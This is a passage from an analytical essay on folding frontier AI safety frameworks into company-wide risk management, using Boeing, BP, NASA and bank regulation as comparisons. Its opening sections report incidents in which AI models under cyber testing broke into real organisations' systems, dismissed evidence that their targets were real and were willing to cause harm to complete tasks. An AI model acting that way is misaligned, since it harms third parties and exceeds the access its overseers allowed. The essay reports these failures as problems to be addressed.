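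OpenAI's list did include hacking, but its framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the company had not yet designated any model as Critical. The framework's main decision rules therefore seem to have put few limits on this model during testing. OpenAI could close this gap in the framework's scope without connecting the framework to anything else.

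OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. All three cases involved tests from an outside supplier, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test systems had internet access without either company knowing. At first, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models.

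This account fits the siloing argument closely. Someone had to check that what the supplier was providing matched the instructions given to the model, and supplier management in other industries consists largely of such checks. Anthropic promised stricter assurance of its suppliers and said that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in. This implies that work meant to measure danger had weaker controls than the rest of the company's work.

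Anthropic later revised this explanation. At the end of August, it attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems in the models' behaviour. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that its first reading had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a task. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this severe. The company also reported a fourth incident that its first search had missed, which occurred in January and involved the same supplier.

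Both causes were necessary for the harm. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been isolated as intended. But a better-behaved model would have stopped when it saw that its target was real, and no supplier contract could have guaranteed that. In its reviews, Anthropic doesn't attribute the misunderstanding with Irregular to the separation of its safety policy from other departments. The reviews show that an operational control failed, as we would expect if risk management were siloed, but a fully integrated company can also misunderstand a supplier.

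Detection was slow. The January incident came to light only in August, and the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. Casar asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs, which an internal auditor would also ask. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to Anthropic's records and staff, so a more impartial answer may follow.

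### Eleven months without filters

A quieter failure supports the siloing argument much better. Anthropic pays outside workers to rate and test its models through what it calls human feedback platforms. It activated its filters against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not cover these platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and had around 133 million exchanges with the models, according to The Next Web, which cites Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

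Outside vendors vetted these workers, and Anthropic found that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers described in its policy. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records of what they would have caught, so nobody could have seen a problem by reviewing the records.

Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it says the discovery makes it more likely that other problems of this kind exist undetected.

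Anthropic had built these filters to meet its own policy, and they worked where the safety team had applied them. The gap was in the company's dealings with its contractors, a part of the business that the people assessing the danger were not looking at. The first *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the filters were still off, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", in the company's later words. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

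A company-wide process would have had two chances to find the gap. Purchasing staff usually ask what a supplier's workers can access, and auditors usually check whether a control operates everywhere it should. Neither check was certain to succeed. An ordinary supplier review concentrates on customer data and trade secrets, and might have approved contractors who could see neither. Finding the problem required purchasing staff's knowledge of who the vendors were and safety specialists' knowledge of why open-ended access to an unfiltered model was dangerous.

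In another failure on the same platforms that spring, a few contractors used a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which ran there without its biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the failure from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

### Why separate need not mean disconnected

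Defenders of separate frameworks can reply that these failures come from poor connections between the framework and the rest of the company. A framework can keep its own thresholds and still direct work throughout the company. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* states that many of its goals need "large company-wide efforts" by people in many departments.

Anthropic says that in 2026 it reassigned product engineers to security work and moved researchers from training to safeguards, while its product teams paused most new features. A safety team with no influence over budgets could not have made these changes. Yet Anthropic says that this effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", so having the whole company's resources did not ensure that anyone noticed this gap.

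The separate process also helped expose the failures. Anthropic disclosed the missing filters and corrected the February rating in its August Risk Report, whereas an entry in an internal risk register would have stayed private. Mowshowitz has many criticisms of the report and was at first sceptical of the exercise, but he now thinks it reveals a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

Going without a separate safety team is also dangerous. Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. Mowshowitz considers this reckless, if true, but adds that the people who make models more capable must also see safety as largely their job.

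At a company that does little besides build frontier models, the safety framework may already be the main risk system. Most of the company's serious risks come from its models, and the executives who make safety decisions, such as Anthropic's chief executive, also control the budget. A separate company-wide risk register might mostly repeat what the framework covers.

But a framework that serves as the main risk system has to cover suppliers, contractors and access to internal systems, as any company's main risk system would. Anthropic had the highest governance score of the twelve companies, yet it missed the gap on its contractor platforms for eleven months.

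The reply is weaker for Google, Meta and Microsoft, where frontier AI is one business among many. Ziosi and colleagues observe that companies have little guidance on how to divide responsibility for frontier AI within a larger company. Their security and purchasing departments serve many other products, and the managers of those departments may never have read the AI division's framework.

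## What happened in other hazardous industries?

Frontier safety frameworks have existed for only about three years, too short a time to show which arrangement best prevents a rare disaster. Aircraft manufacturers, oil companies, space agencies and banks have faced similar choices for decades. After some of their failures, investigators and judges examined the kind of internal records that AI developers rarely publish.

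### Boeing's risk process left out aircraft safety

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety.

In *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Judge Zurn (2021) let the main claim against Boeing's directors go ahead. At that stage, a judge must treat well-supported allegations as true. The case ended in a $237.5 million settlement, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*, so no trial tested the facts. But the shareholders had obtained more than 44,000 internal documents before they wrote their final complaint.

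On paper, Boeing's risk management was close to fully integrated. All business units contributed to a company-wide risk process called Enterprise Risk Visibility. Each year, the board's Audit Committee reviewed the top strategic, operational and compliance risks and reported them to the full board, and internal auditors used the results to plan their work.

According to the complaint, the process concentrated on production and finance and did not address aircraft safety. The auditors took their priorities from the same process, so their plans also omitted aircraft safety. No board committee was responsible for it. Seven weeks after the first crash, the chief compliance officer's risk update to the Audit Committee still did not list product safety. At the same meetings, the board set aside five minutes for eight "watch items", including the supply and factory problems delaying 737 MAX deliveries.

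Boeing also had a specialist body, the Safety Review Board, where mid-level managers dealt with safety concerns, but it did not report to the board of directors. In the summer of 2018, a senior manager at the 737 factory warned a superior that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane. Neither his warning nor similar ones from other employees reached the directors.

Boeing's company-wide risk process therefore did not cover the main danger, and its safety process had no access to the board. The case favours connecting the two processes over fully integrating or fully separating them.

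The Boeing case is weaker evidence of dilution. Nothing in the opinion suggests that staff scored a crash by its cost to Boeing and ranked it too low. By 2020 Boeing put its own costs at more than $22 billion, whereas 346 deaths come to about $3.5 billion at $10 million per life, roughly the value that US transport officials used at the time. A company can neglect a danger even when a disaster would cost its owners more than the harm to the victims, so making AI developers pay for more of the damage would not guarantee that their boards attend to the risk.

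### What Delaware expects of directors

The shareholders relied on a duty of oversight named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case. Directors can breach it by failing to set up any system for reporting on the company's risks, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring the information they get from it. The shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were not doing their job, not just that they were careless. Judges often call this one of the hardest claims in company law to win.

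*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding for a company's most important safety risks. An ice cream manufacturer had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three customers died. Its board had no committee on food safety, no regular schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Delaware's Supreme Court held that food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, and that directors could not leave it to management's discretion.

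Zurn found the allegations against Boeing's board "remarkably similar". The directors had received updates that mentioned safety, but managers had decided when to send them and what to include. Boeing's lawyers pointed out that the board had followed the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) review of the plane. Zurn replied that complying with a regulator's rules does not show that the board has its own system for monitoring safety.

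*Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the ruling in a series of recent cases in which the same court allowed such claims after product-safety disasters. Directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system, but they have wide discretion over its design, and the law does not require the system to work. The claim also belongs to the company, so although Zurn calls the dead and their families the primary victims, the lawsuit concerned the billions of dollars that Boeing and its investors had lost.

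After the second crash, Boeing's board created a temporary committee on aircraft policies. In August 2019 it created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee the design, production and operation of the company's aircraft. Employees' complaints could reach the board through a new safety organisation. That December, the compliance chief's risk report included a "Safety" category for the first time, which connected the specialists' work to the company-wide risk process.

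A committee's usefulness depends on how much attention its members give it. More than half of the temporary committee's eighteen fact-finding sessions had only one director present. In January 2024, more than four years after the permanent committee began work, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled its bolts. Nobody died, but the new reporting lines had not prevented a basic manufacturing failure.

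### BP measured the wrong kind of safety

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of federal investigators, BP set up an independent panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), often called the Baker Panel, looked at how the company managed the danger of major accidents, but did not investigate the cause of the explosion.

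The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other failures that can lead to an explosion. BP had mainly used injury rates to judge both, and managers took the improving rates as a sign that the refineries were under control.

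A hypothetical example shows why they could not learn this from injury rates. Suppose a refinery has 100 minor injuries a year and a 1-in-500 annual chance of an explosion that would kill or injure 185 people. The explosion risk adds 0.37 to the expected yearly total of deaths and injuries. If managers halve the minor injuries while neglected maintenance triples the chance of an explosion, the expected total still falls from about 100 to 51. In most years no explosion happens, and the recorded total falls to 50.

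BP did collect some data on process safety, but each refinery reported to the level above, where staff combined the results. By the time the figures formally reached the head of the refining and marketing business, they no longer showed how any single refinery was doing. Merging entries in an enterprise risk register can hide details in the same way.

The panel also criticised BP's audits. They relied on the company's own auditors and mostly checked whether the required systems existed, not whether those systems made the refineries safer. The same problems appeared in one audit after another.

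Reporting to the board is of little use if the reports are misleading. Unlike Boeing, BP already had a board committee that received annual reports, and from 1999 to 2005 these covered process safety, including the standards BP had introduced for assessing major accidents. Yet the panel found a "substantial gulf" between how well the safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked.

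The Baker Panel recommended an integrated system for managing process safety, with clear responsibilities at every level from the board to the refineries. It also called for separate indicators for process safety and an independent monitor who would report to the board every year for at least five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal investigative agency that had urged BP to set up the panel, recommended adding a director with expertise in process safety to BP's board.

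These recommendations support integrating safety work into daily operations while measuring catastrophic risk separately from ordinary safety statistics. An AI developer could make BP's mistake by treating a drop in customer complaints or blocked requests as evidence that a catastrophe has become less likely.

The panel thought its findings applied well beyond BP, and the US Department of Energy (2007) circulated them as a warning for its own facilities. BP had a worse disaster in April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded and 11 people died. The panel's recommendations had covered refineries, not offshore wells. A remedy limited to the part of the business where the last accident happened can leave the same weakness elsewhere.

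### NASA's safety staff depended on the programme they checked

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers had already decided that the strike was only a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's organisation contributed as much to the accident as the foam did.

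NASA had safety offices at its headquarters and space centres, but programmes such as the shuttle paid for much of their work. A programme's budget affected how much safety support it could "buy". Safety staff who delayed a launch therefore created problems for the people who funded their jobs. They also lacked the resources to do their own detailed analyses, so programme representatives usually had better information in meetings.

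Lines of responsibility were also unclear. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. He advised the programme on safety and also organised the supposedly independent review of its safety preparations, so in effect he had to assess his own work.

Outsiders had warned NASA for years that its safety oversight lacked independence. The commission on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster called for an independent safety office, and NASA created one at headquarters without giving it direct authority or control over funding. Government auditors criticised the arrangement in 1990. After several near misses in 1999, a review team again found too little independence. In 2002, a task force proposed giving an independent safety body the power to stop any launch.

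*Columbia*'s investigators compared NASA with organisations that had better records. The US Navy's reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Only a separate technical authority with its own funding, and not the people responsible for cost and schedule, could change the programme's technical requirements or grant exceptions to them.

The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation, independently checks rockets for the US Air Force before launch. The rockets it checked had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The difference is encouraging but not conclusive, because the two groups may also have differed in design, budget and experience.

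The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a similar authority for NASA, responsible for technical requirements and all exceptions to them. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, explained: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board also wanted annual progress reports to Congress, to make it harder for NASA to let the reform lapse again.

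This is the strongest support for separation in the four cases, but it supports a safety body that has independent authority and is still involved in the work. NASA's problem was that its safety staff were independent only in name. The Navy's technical authority has its own funding and the final say on requirements, and it also takes part in the design, construction and operation of every reactor. The investigators warned against handing safety to an office that only observes from outside.

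The investigation also found that the engineers who studied the foam strike were well led and had the right expertise, but had little direct contact with the managers running the mission. The investigators considered this the main reason communication was so poor. NASA tracked 5,396 separate hazards in its list of critical items, but no office in the programme was responsible for assessing how they might combine, so the list did not give managers a picture of the overall danger.

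### Why large banks face extra rules

Banks had some of the most developed risk management of any industry before the 2008 financial crisis. They estimated their possible losses daily and held capital, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. But each bank mainly measured its own possible losses, and the failure of a very large bank also causes losses for other banks, borrowers and taxpayers.

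The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, responded with an additional capital requirement for the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Its reason, much the same as the dilution argument, was that a decision can be rational for a bank but bad for the financial system.

The surcharge ranges from 1% to 3.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. It is added to the 7% that ordinary banks need, which includes a standard buffer. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a 2% surcharge therefore needs another $20 billion from shareholders. If its capital falls too low, it must limit dividends and bonuses.

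Regulators set the surcharge according to the damage a failure would cause, not the bank's own estimate of how likely it is to fail. They give equal weight to five factors: the bank's size, its links to other institutions, how hard it would be to replace, its complexity and its activity across borders. The US Federal Reserve explained its own version of the surcharge in 2015 with a simple equation:

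probability of failure × damage = the same product for an ordinary large bank

If a giant bank's failure would do four times as much damage as a smaller bank's, the giant bank should hold enough capital to make its failure one-quarter as likely. The capital requirement is based on harm to society, even though the bank's risk register doesn't include that harm.

The largest banks must also write resolution plans, or "living wills", that explain how they could fail without destabilizing the rest of the financial system. American regulators can reject a plan and restrict the bank's business until it produces a better one. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five large banks. One of them, Wells Fargo, did not fix all the problems in time, so regulators temporarily barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies.

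These rules support separate limits, because regulators did not trust ordinary risk management to account for harm to outsiders. But they also work through ordinary risk management. Capital is expensive, so a bank can charge its divisions for the extra amount, which gives managers a reason to avoid activities that raise the surcharge even if they never think about a financial crisis. An AI developer could similarly charge its product teams for the danger their models pose to the public.

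The rules did not prevent the collapse of Credit Suisse in 2023. The bank had met its capital requirements until days before its rescue, and it had a resolution plan. The Swiss authorities instead arranged a takeover with public support, partly because they feared that carrying out the plan would cause wider panic.

### Limits on deaths in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear regulators use numerical risk thresholds based on harm to people. For large aircraft, the FAA and its European counterpart sort equipment failures by their consequences. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets a maximum and a much lower target for the risk of accidents at nuclear sites.

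| Field | Harm | Highest acceptable frequency | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | "Hazardous" failure: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ per flight-hour | – |
| Aviation | "Catastrophic" failure: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour | – |
| UK nuclear | Death of any given person outside the site | 10⁻⁴ a year | 10⁻⁶ a year |
| UK nuclear | An accident causing 100 or more deaths | 10⁻⁵ a year | 10⁻⁷ a year |

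The figure of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, came from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. That gave a rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight-hour for all system failures together. Regulators then assumed that a plane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the rate by 100, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each.

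For a fleet of 1,000 planes that each fly 3,000 hours a year, the limit allows each type of catastrophic failure about once in 333 years. Engineers reach such low failure rates largely through backup systems. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 flight-hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The rules also forbid a design in which any single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

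MCAS depended on a single sensor. According to the facts Zurn set out, Boeing's analysts recognised that a malfunction could be catastrophic if pilots took more than ten seconds to respond. They assumed that pilots would respond within four, so they rated a dangerous outcome as almost impossible. This wrong assumption about human behaviour made a strict limit almost useless. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the software would cause a fatal accident every two to three years.

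A company that only has to meet a risk limit can stop improving once it does. British law addresses this by also requiring nuclear operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under that rule, the hypothetical AI developer would have to buy the $1 billion safeguard that prevents $1.25 billion of expected harm.

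The same developer's original risk of 0.2% a year is 200 times the British maximum for an accident that kills 100 people, and the AI catastrophe in the example would be far larger. This comparison shows that a risk that might look acceptable to investors can far exceed regulators' limits for other dangerous technologies, although AI developers cannot estimate their risks precisely enough to treat the ratio as a measurement.

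### Which lessons still apply to AI

Airliners, refineries and nuclear plants have long accident records, and their designs stay much the same for years. Regulators can ground a plane or shut down a reactor. By contrast, frontier AI has no record of catastrophes, its developers replace their models every few months, and few governments can stop a release.

The numerical limits are the hardest to transfer to AI. If an event has not happened in *n* years, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/*n* a year. The Navy's 5,500 accident-free reactor-years suggest a rate below about one per 1,800 reactor-years. Three years of frontier frameworks without a catastrophe would rule out only rates above about one a year. A nuclear site would need 300,000 accident-free years to show by experience alone that it meets the limit for 100 deaths.

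Nuclear engineers get around this by combining the failure rates of individual parts. AI developers lack records of such rates, and they face attackers who search for weaknesses. An attacker who finds a way past one filter may get past a similar one with the same trick, so multiplying the filters' failure rates could make the system look far safer than it is.

The capital surcharge depends on a regulator because few banks would voluntarily hold much more capital than their competitors, which would usually lower their shareholders' return. AI developers are in the same position when an expensive safeguard benefits mainly the public. A developer can still write the equivalent of a resolution plan, setting out how to withdraw a dangerous model and who would do it, but without a regulator nobody outside the company can reject a poor plan.

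NASA had fewer of these advantages than the other industries. It had flown the shuttle only 113 times, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that treating such an experimental vehicle as routine was one of the agency's mistakes. The shuttle also had no outside regulator, only an advisory panel. NASA's lesson about independence is therefore the easiest to apply to AI. The team that wants to release a model should not control the budget of the people who decide whether it has crossed a threshold, and should not be able to grant itself exceptions.

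Complete independence is impossible inside one company, where the chief executive usually controls both budgets. But an AI company could copy the Navy's reactor programme, which appoints its director for at least eight years. The long term makes it harder to replace the director for giving unwelcome advice.

Directors can also apply Boeing's lesson without accident data. They can demand regular reports on catastrophic risk, and a direct route for employees' warnings, before anyone can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. BP's experience shows that those reports need indicators specific to catastrophic risk, but these are harder to choose for AI because refinery managers know that leaks and overdue inspections can come before an explosion, whereas AI developers have to guess which signs matter. The failures of 2026 suggest some candidates, such as how many access routes lack a required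 filter and how long staff take to stop a test after an alert.

The evidence for all these lessons calls for caution, because investigators look for organisational faults after a disaster and might find similar faults at companies that never had an accident. *Columbia*'s investigators partly avoided this problem by studying successful organisations, but they chose those organisations because of their success. The shareholders suing Boeing also named six airlines with better board oversight of safety, though running an airline is a different business from building planes.

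The timing of these safety changes may matter more for AI than any of the structures they created. The Navy began its submarine safety programme two months after it lost the USS *Thresher* in 1963. BP had serious incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000 but did not fully apply the lessons at its American refineries before the Texas City explosion. Boeing's board created its safety committees only after a second crash. An AI developer may not be able to make such changes after a catastrophe, so it would have to make changes of this size in response to near misses, such as the incidents in which models broke into real systems during tests.

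## How would catastrophic AI risk be built into company-wide risk management?

The reforms after the Boeing, BP and NASA accidents tried to connect safety specialists with directors, budgets and auditors while keeping the specialists independent of the people whose work they checked. Proposals for AI developers have the same aim. The most detailed proposal starts with a limit on harm to the public and derives a test score from it.

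### From a limit on harm to a test score

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk management into identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. It is the source of the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used to score companies' frameworks.

A developer first identifies risks using published lists of AI risks. It may leave out a risk only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it must record its reasons. Testers inside and outside the company then search for dangers without a fixed list. For instance, they might notice that a model that can read very long documents can help develop a biological weapon by using papers the user supplies, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. Staff then write step-by-step scenarios for the worst and most likely dangers.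 This reduces the chance that a danger goes unmanaged because no threshold covers it.

The developer then sets a risk threshold, which Campos and colleagues call a risk tolerance. Ideally, it states the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm in a given period. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the threshold, as they do in aviation, and that until then developers should consult the public and document their own thresholds.

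A model's test score can serve as the key risk indicator. Each level of that indicator requires a certain level of a key control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works. In a fictional example from the paper, a developer wants to keep the chance of causing more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must protect it to the third of RAND's five security levels.

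An invented calculation shows how the limit, the test score and the safeguard fit together. Let q be the yearly probability that attackers steal the model, and s the probability that they then use it to cause more than $500 million in damage. The developer needs:

q × s ≤ 1%

Greater hacking ability raises s, so the benchmark score is used as a proxy for s. Better security lowers q, the chance of theft. If experts put s at 20% for a model that scores 60%, the company must keep q at or below 5% a year. For a more capable model with an s of 50%, q must be no more than 2%.

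The calculation also works in reverse. If the best available security leaves a 4% chance of theft, the developer cannot have a model with an s above 25%. Campos and colleagues would want the developer to halt development until its controls improve. They think developers will often have to limit a model's abilities, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks.

Theft is only one route to the harm. Campos and colleagues treat the threshold as a budget that the developer divides among capabilities, and the developer could also divide it among routes. Suppose it allows 0.5% for theft and 0.5% for misuse of the public product, then gives contractors unfiltered access, which adds 0.3%. The total of 1.3% exceeds the limit, even though the safeguards on the two planned routes work as intended. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms were a gap of this kind. The method requires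 a full list of access routes, and much of that information is in the developer's purchasing and IT departments.

Most of the difficulty lies in estimating s. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing the group's answers. The experts might decide which tasks a model must complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then form a benchmark tied to a real-world risk. But Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given safeguard keeps risk below the limit. If s were really 60% instead of 20%, a 5% chance of theft would produce a 3% yearly risk, three times the limit, even though both indicators looked satisfactory.

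Benchmarks also become less useful as models' scores rise. Microsoft's early screening of models uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's document. A developer that replaces a benchmark has to work out again how scores relate to harm, and each time it could loosen the limit without appearing to change it.

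A developer can match safeguards to a model's abilities without estimating harm. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on European rules, does this for cyberattacks. One risk tier covers models that can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that stops most thieves. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants the advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be sufficient, but nobody can calculate whether they are without a stated limit on harm.

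Treatment means putting the safeguards in place and checking both indicators throughout training and use. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of the preparation before the final training run, when there is more time and less pressure to meet a release date. Developers can often predict roughly how capable a larger model will be, so they can start work on the safeguards it will need.

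In the governance structure Campos and colleagues propose, a senior manager owns each risk and makes the decisions about it. A chief risk officer runs the process and challenges those decisions but owns none of the risks, so deadlines and sales targets are less likely to sway the officer's advice. A central team, which most industries call enterprise risk management (ERM), supports the officer and prepares reports for the board. The proposal therefore places a frontier safety framework and an ERM team in the same structure, with a limit based on harm to society.

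### Who would sit in each line?

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) applies the three lines model to AI developers and identifies who would fill each role.

| Line | People at an AI developer | What they tell the board |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads and product managers, up to an executive such as the chief scientific officer | The level of risk, and whether the company is meeting its risk objectives |
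| Second | Risk, legal and compliance teams, with a chief risk officer accountable for the process | The level of risk and the results of risk management, through the chief risk officer |
| Third | Internal auditors, under a chief audit executive | Whether the risk management works and how far to trust the other reports |

Schuett prefers to make one executive ultimately responsible, because shared responsibility can leave nobody in charge. For the same reason, he advises large technology companies to expand the duties of their existing risk teams rather than create a separate AI team. He would generally avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, whose members rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

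That advice predates the first frontier safety framework, and it fits catastrophic risk less well than ordinary AI risk. Schuett himself observes that the existing teams mostly deal with business risks such as lawsuits and damage to reputation. A team used to scoring events by how much the firm would lose could cause dilution. It would also lack the technical knowledge to challenge a research lead, much as NASA's safety staff lacked the resources to do their own analyses. It would be better for technical specialists to judge the danger and for the central risk team to run the process.

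In a 2015 survey covering 166 countries, 75% of the internal auditors who knew the three lines model said their organisation followed it. However, Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. It failed to prevent past scandals, although some of those companies may have applied it badly. Critics say that profit still drives the first line, that second-line staff often lack the skill or independence to object, and that several layers of checking can create a false sense of security.

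### What internal auditors could check

Somewhat more evidence supports internal audit by itself. Schuett cites a survey of audit chiefs at 37 multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But perceptions are weak evidence about rare disasters, because a manager can feel safer while the chance of a catastrophe stays the same.

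Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that directors need a source of information that executives do not control. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what managers tell them. For example, the chief risk officer might report that a model's risk is low, but the chief audit executive could tell directors that the method behind the estimate is flawed.

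Auditors could also check whether the company follows its safety framework in substance, even when a pause would be expensive. They could attend the meetings where staff discuss test results, interview staff and ask how the company chose which dangers to test for. Employees who fear retaliation could also bring complaints, such as worries about a model, to the auditors, who do not answer to the research lead.

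Schuett concedes that audits slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that would have taken weeks or months more to fix. Executives can also informally influence auditors who are formally independent. Few people have expertise in both AI and auditing, so a new audit team might miss the most important problems.

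According to Schuett, who relied on public information up to 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not seem to have a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit function. Campos and colleagues note that many stock exchanges, including New York's, require listed companies to have internal auditors. But Boeing's audit plans showed that having internal auditors does not guarantee that they look at safety, so a listed AI developer's auditors might not look at model safety.

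Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the work internal auditors could do into audits of the model, of the systems around it and of governance. An audit of the model tests its abilities and filters directly. It needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around the filters. An audit of the surrounding systems tests access controls, record-keeping and incident response where people use the model. IT auditors already have many of the skills this requires, and its results stay current longer.

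The failures of 2026 suggest that developers should not leave the surrounding systems until later, because testing Anthropic's biological filters on its main products would have missed the contractor platforms.

Annual audits may also be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a company could release three between audits. It could instead review governance annually, check access controls quarterly and monitor a few critical controls continuously. Gomez and colleagues also favour having an internal audit chief work with outside specialists. The chief can see the most sensitive material, and the specialists can examine parts of it under tighter restrictions, for example in a secure room.

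### How companies with many products handle it

At companies that mainly develop frontier models, the people responsible for catastrophic AI risk are at or near the top, such as Anthropic's chief executive and the board committee that oversees OpenAI's framework. Larger companies use different arrangements. In the 2025 frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues compared, Google gave responsibility to its AGI Safety Council and Microsoft to its executive officers. Microsoft's officers have authority over the whole company, but they also have to divide their attention among its many businesses.

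Microsoft says its framework is integrated with a wider programme that governs all its AI models and systems. Staff screen its most advanced models at several points in training and before release, and at least every six months. If a model shows frontier abilities, they test it more closely and rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that bring the rating down to medium or low. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk.

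This arrangement addresses some of the problems of siloing. The wider AI programme covers risks outside the framework's list, and employees, customers and outsiders can report concerns. Experts who are independent of the model's developers decide when to bring in outside testers. But a programme for all AI products is not a risk process for the whole company, so a safety framework can be well connected to other AI work and still have no effect on the enterprise risk register or the audit plan.

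Microsoft also assesses how much danger a model adds beyond existing tools, including models that anyone can download. If another company releases a dangerous model, the added danger from Microsoft's model may fall even though its abilities have not changed. This can be a reasonable way to judge a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the total danger can keep growing while each company reports adding little.

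In a 2022 review, Schuett found that the large technology companies all seemed to have internal auditors, but these auditors often neglected the risks AI poses to society. He would add AI specialists to the existing audit teams at Google, Meta and Amazon. Smaller developers would have to build an audit team from scratch.

Companies also voluntarily describe their practices through the *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly wealthy countries. The framework grew out of a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI. The OECD's analysis found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society, according to Reuters' *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). This finding relies on companies' own accounts of how they assess risk and does not cover whether the results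 change budgets.

The submissions also vary in length. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon's at 23 pages and that of the Japanese company ABEJA at 10. A long answer is not necessarily useful. To show how well it has connected its processes, a company would have to state whether frontier risks appear in its enterprise register, on what scale, and when internal auditors last examined them. In March 2026, the OECD announced that a revised version of the reporting framework was coming.

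### One register with separate limits

None of these proposals fully sets out how to connect a separate framework to ERM, though Campos and colleagues come closest. The design below combines their proposal with Schuett's reporting lines and lessons from other industries. It has one register for the whole company, a severity scale based on harm to people, limits that business units cannot trade away, and a reporting line to the board that is independent of the product organisation.

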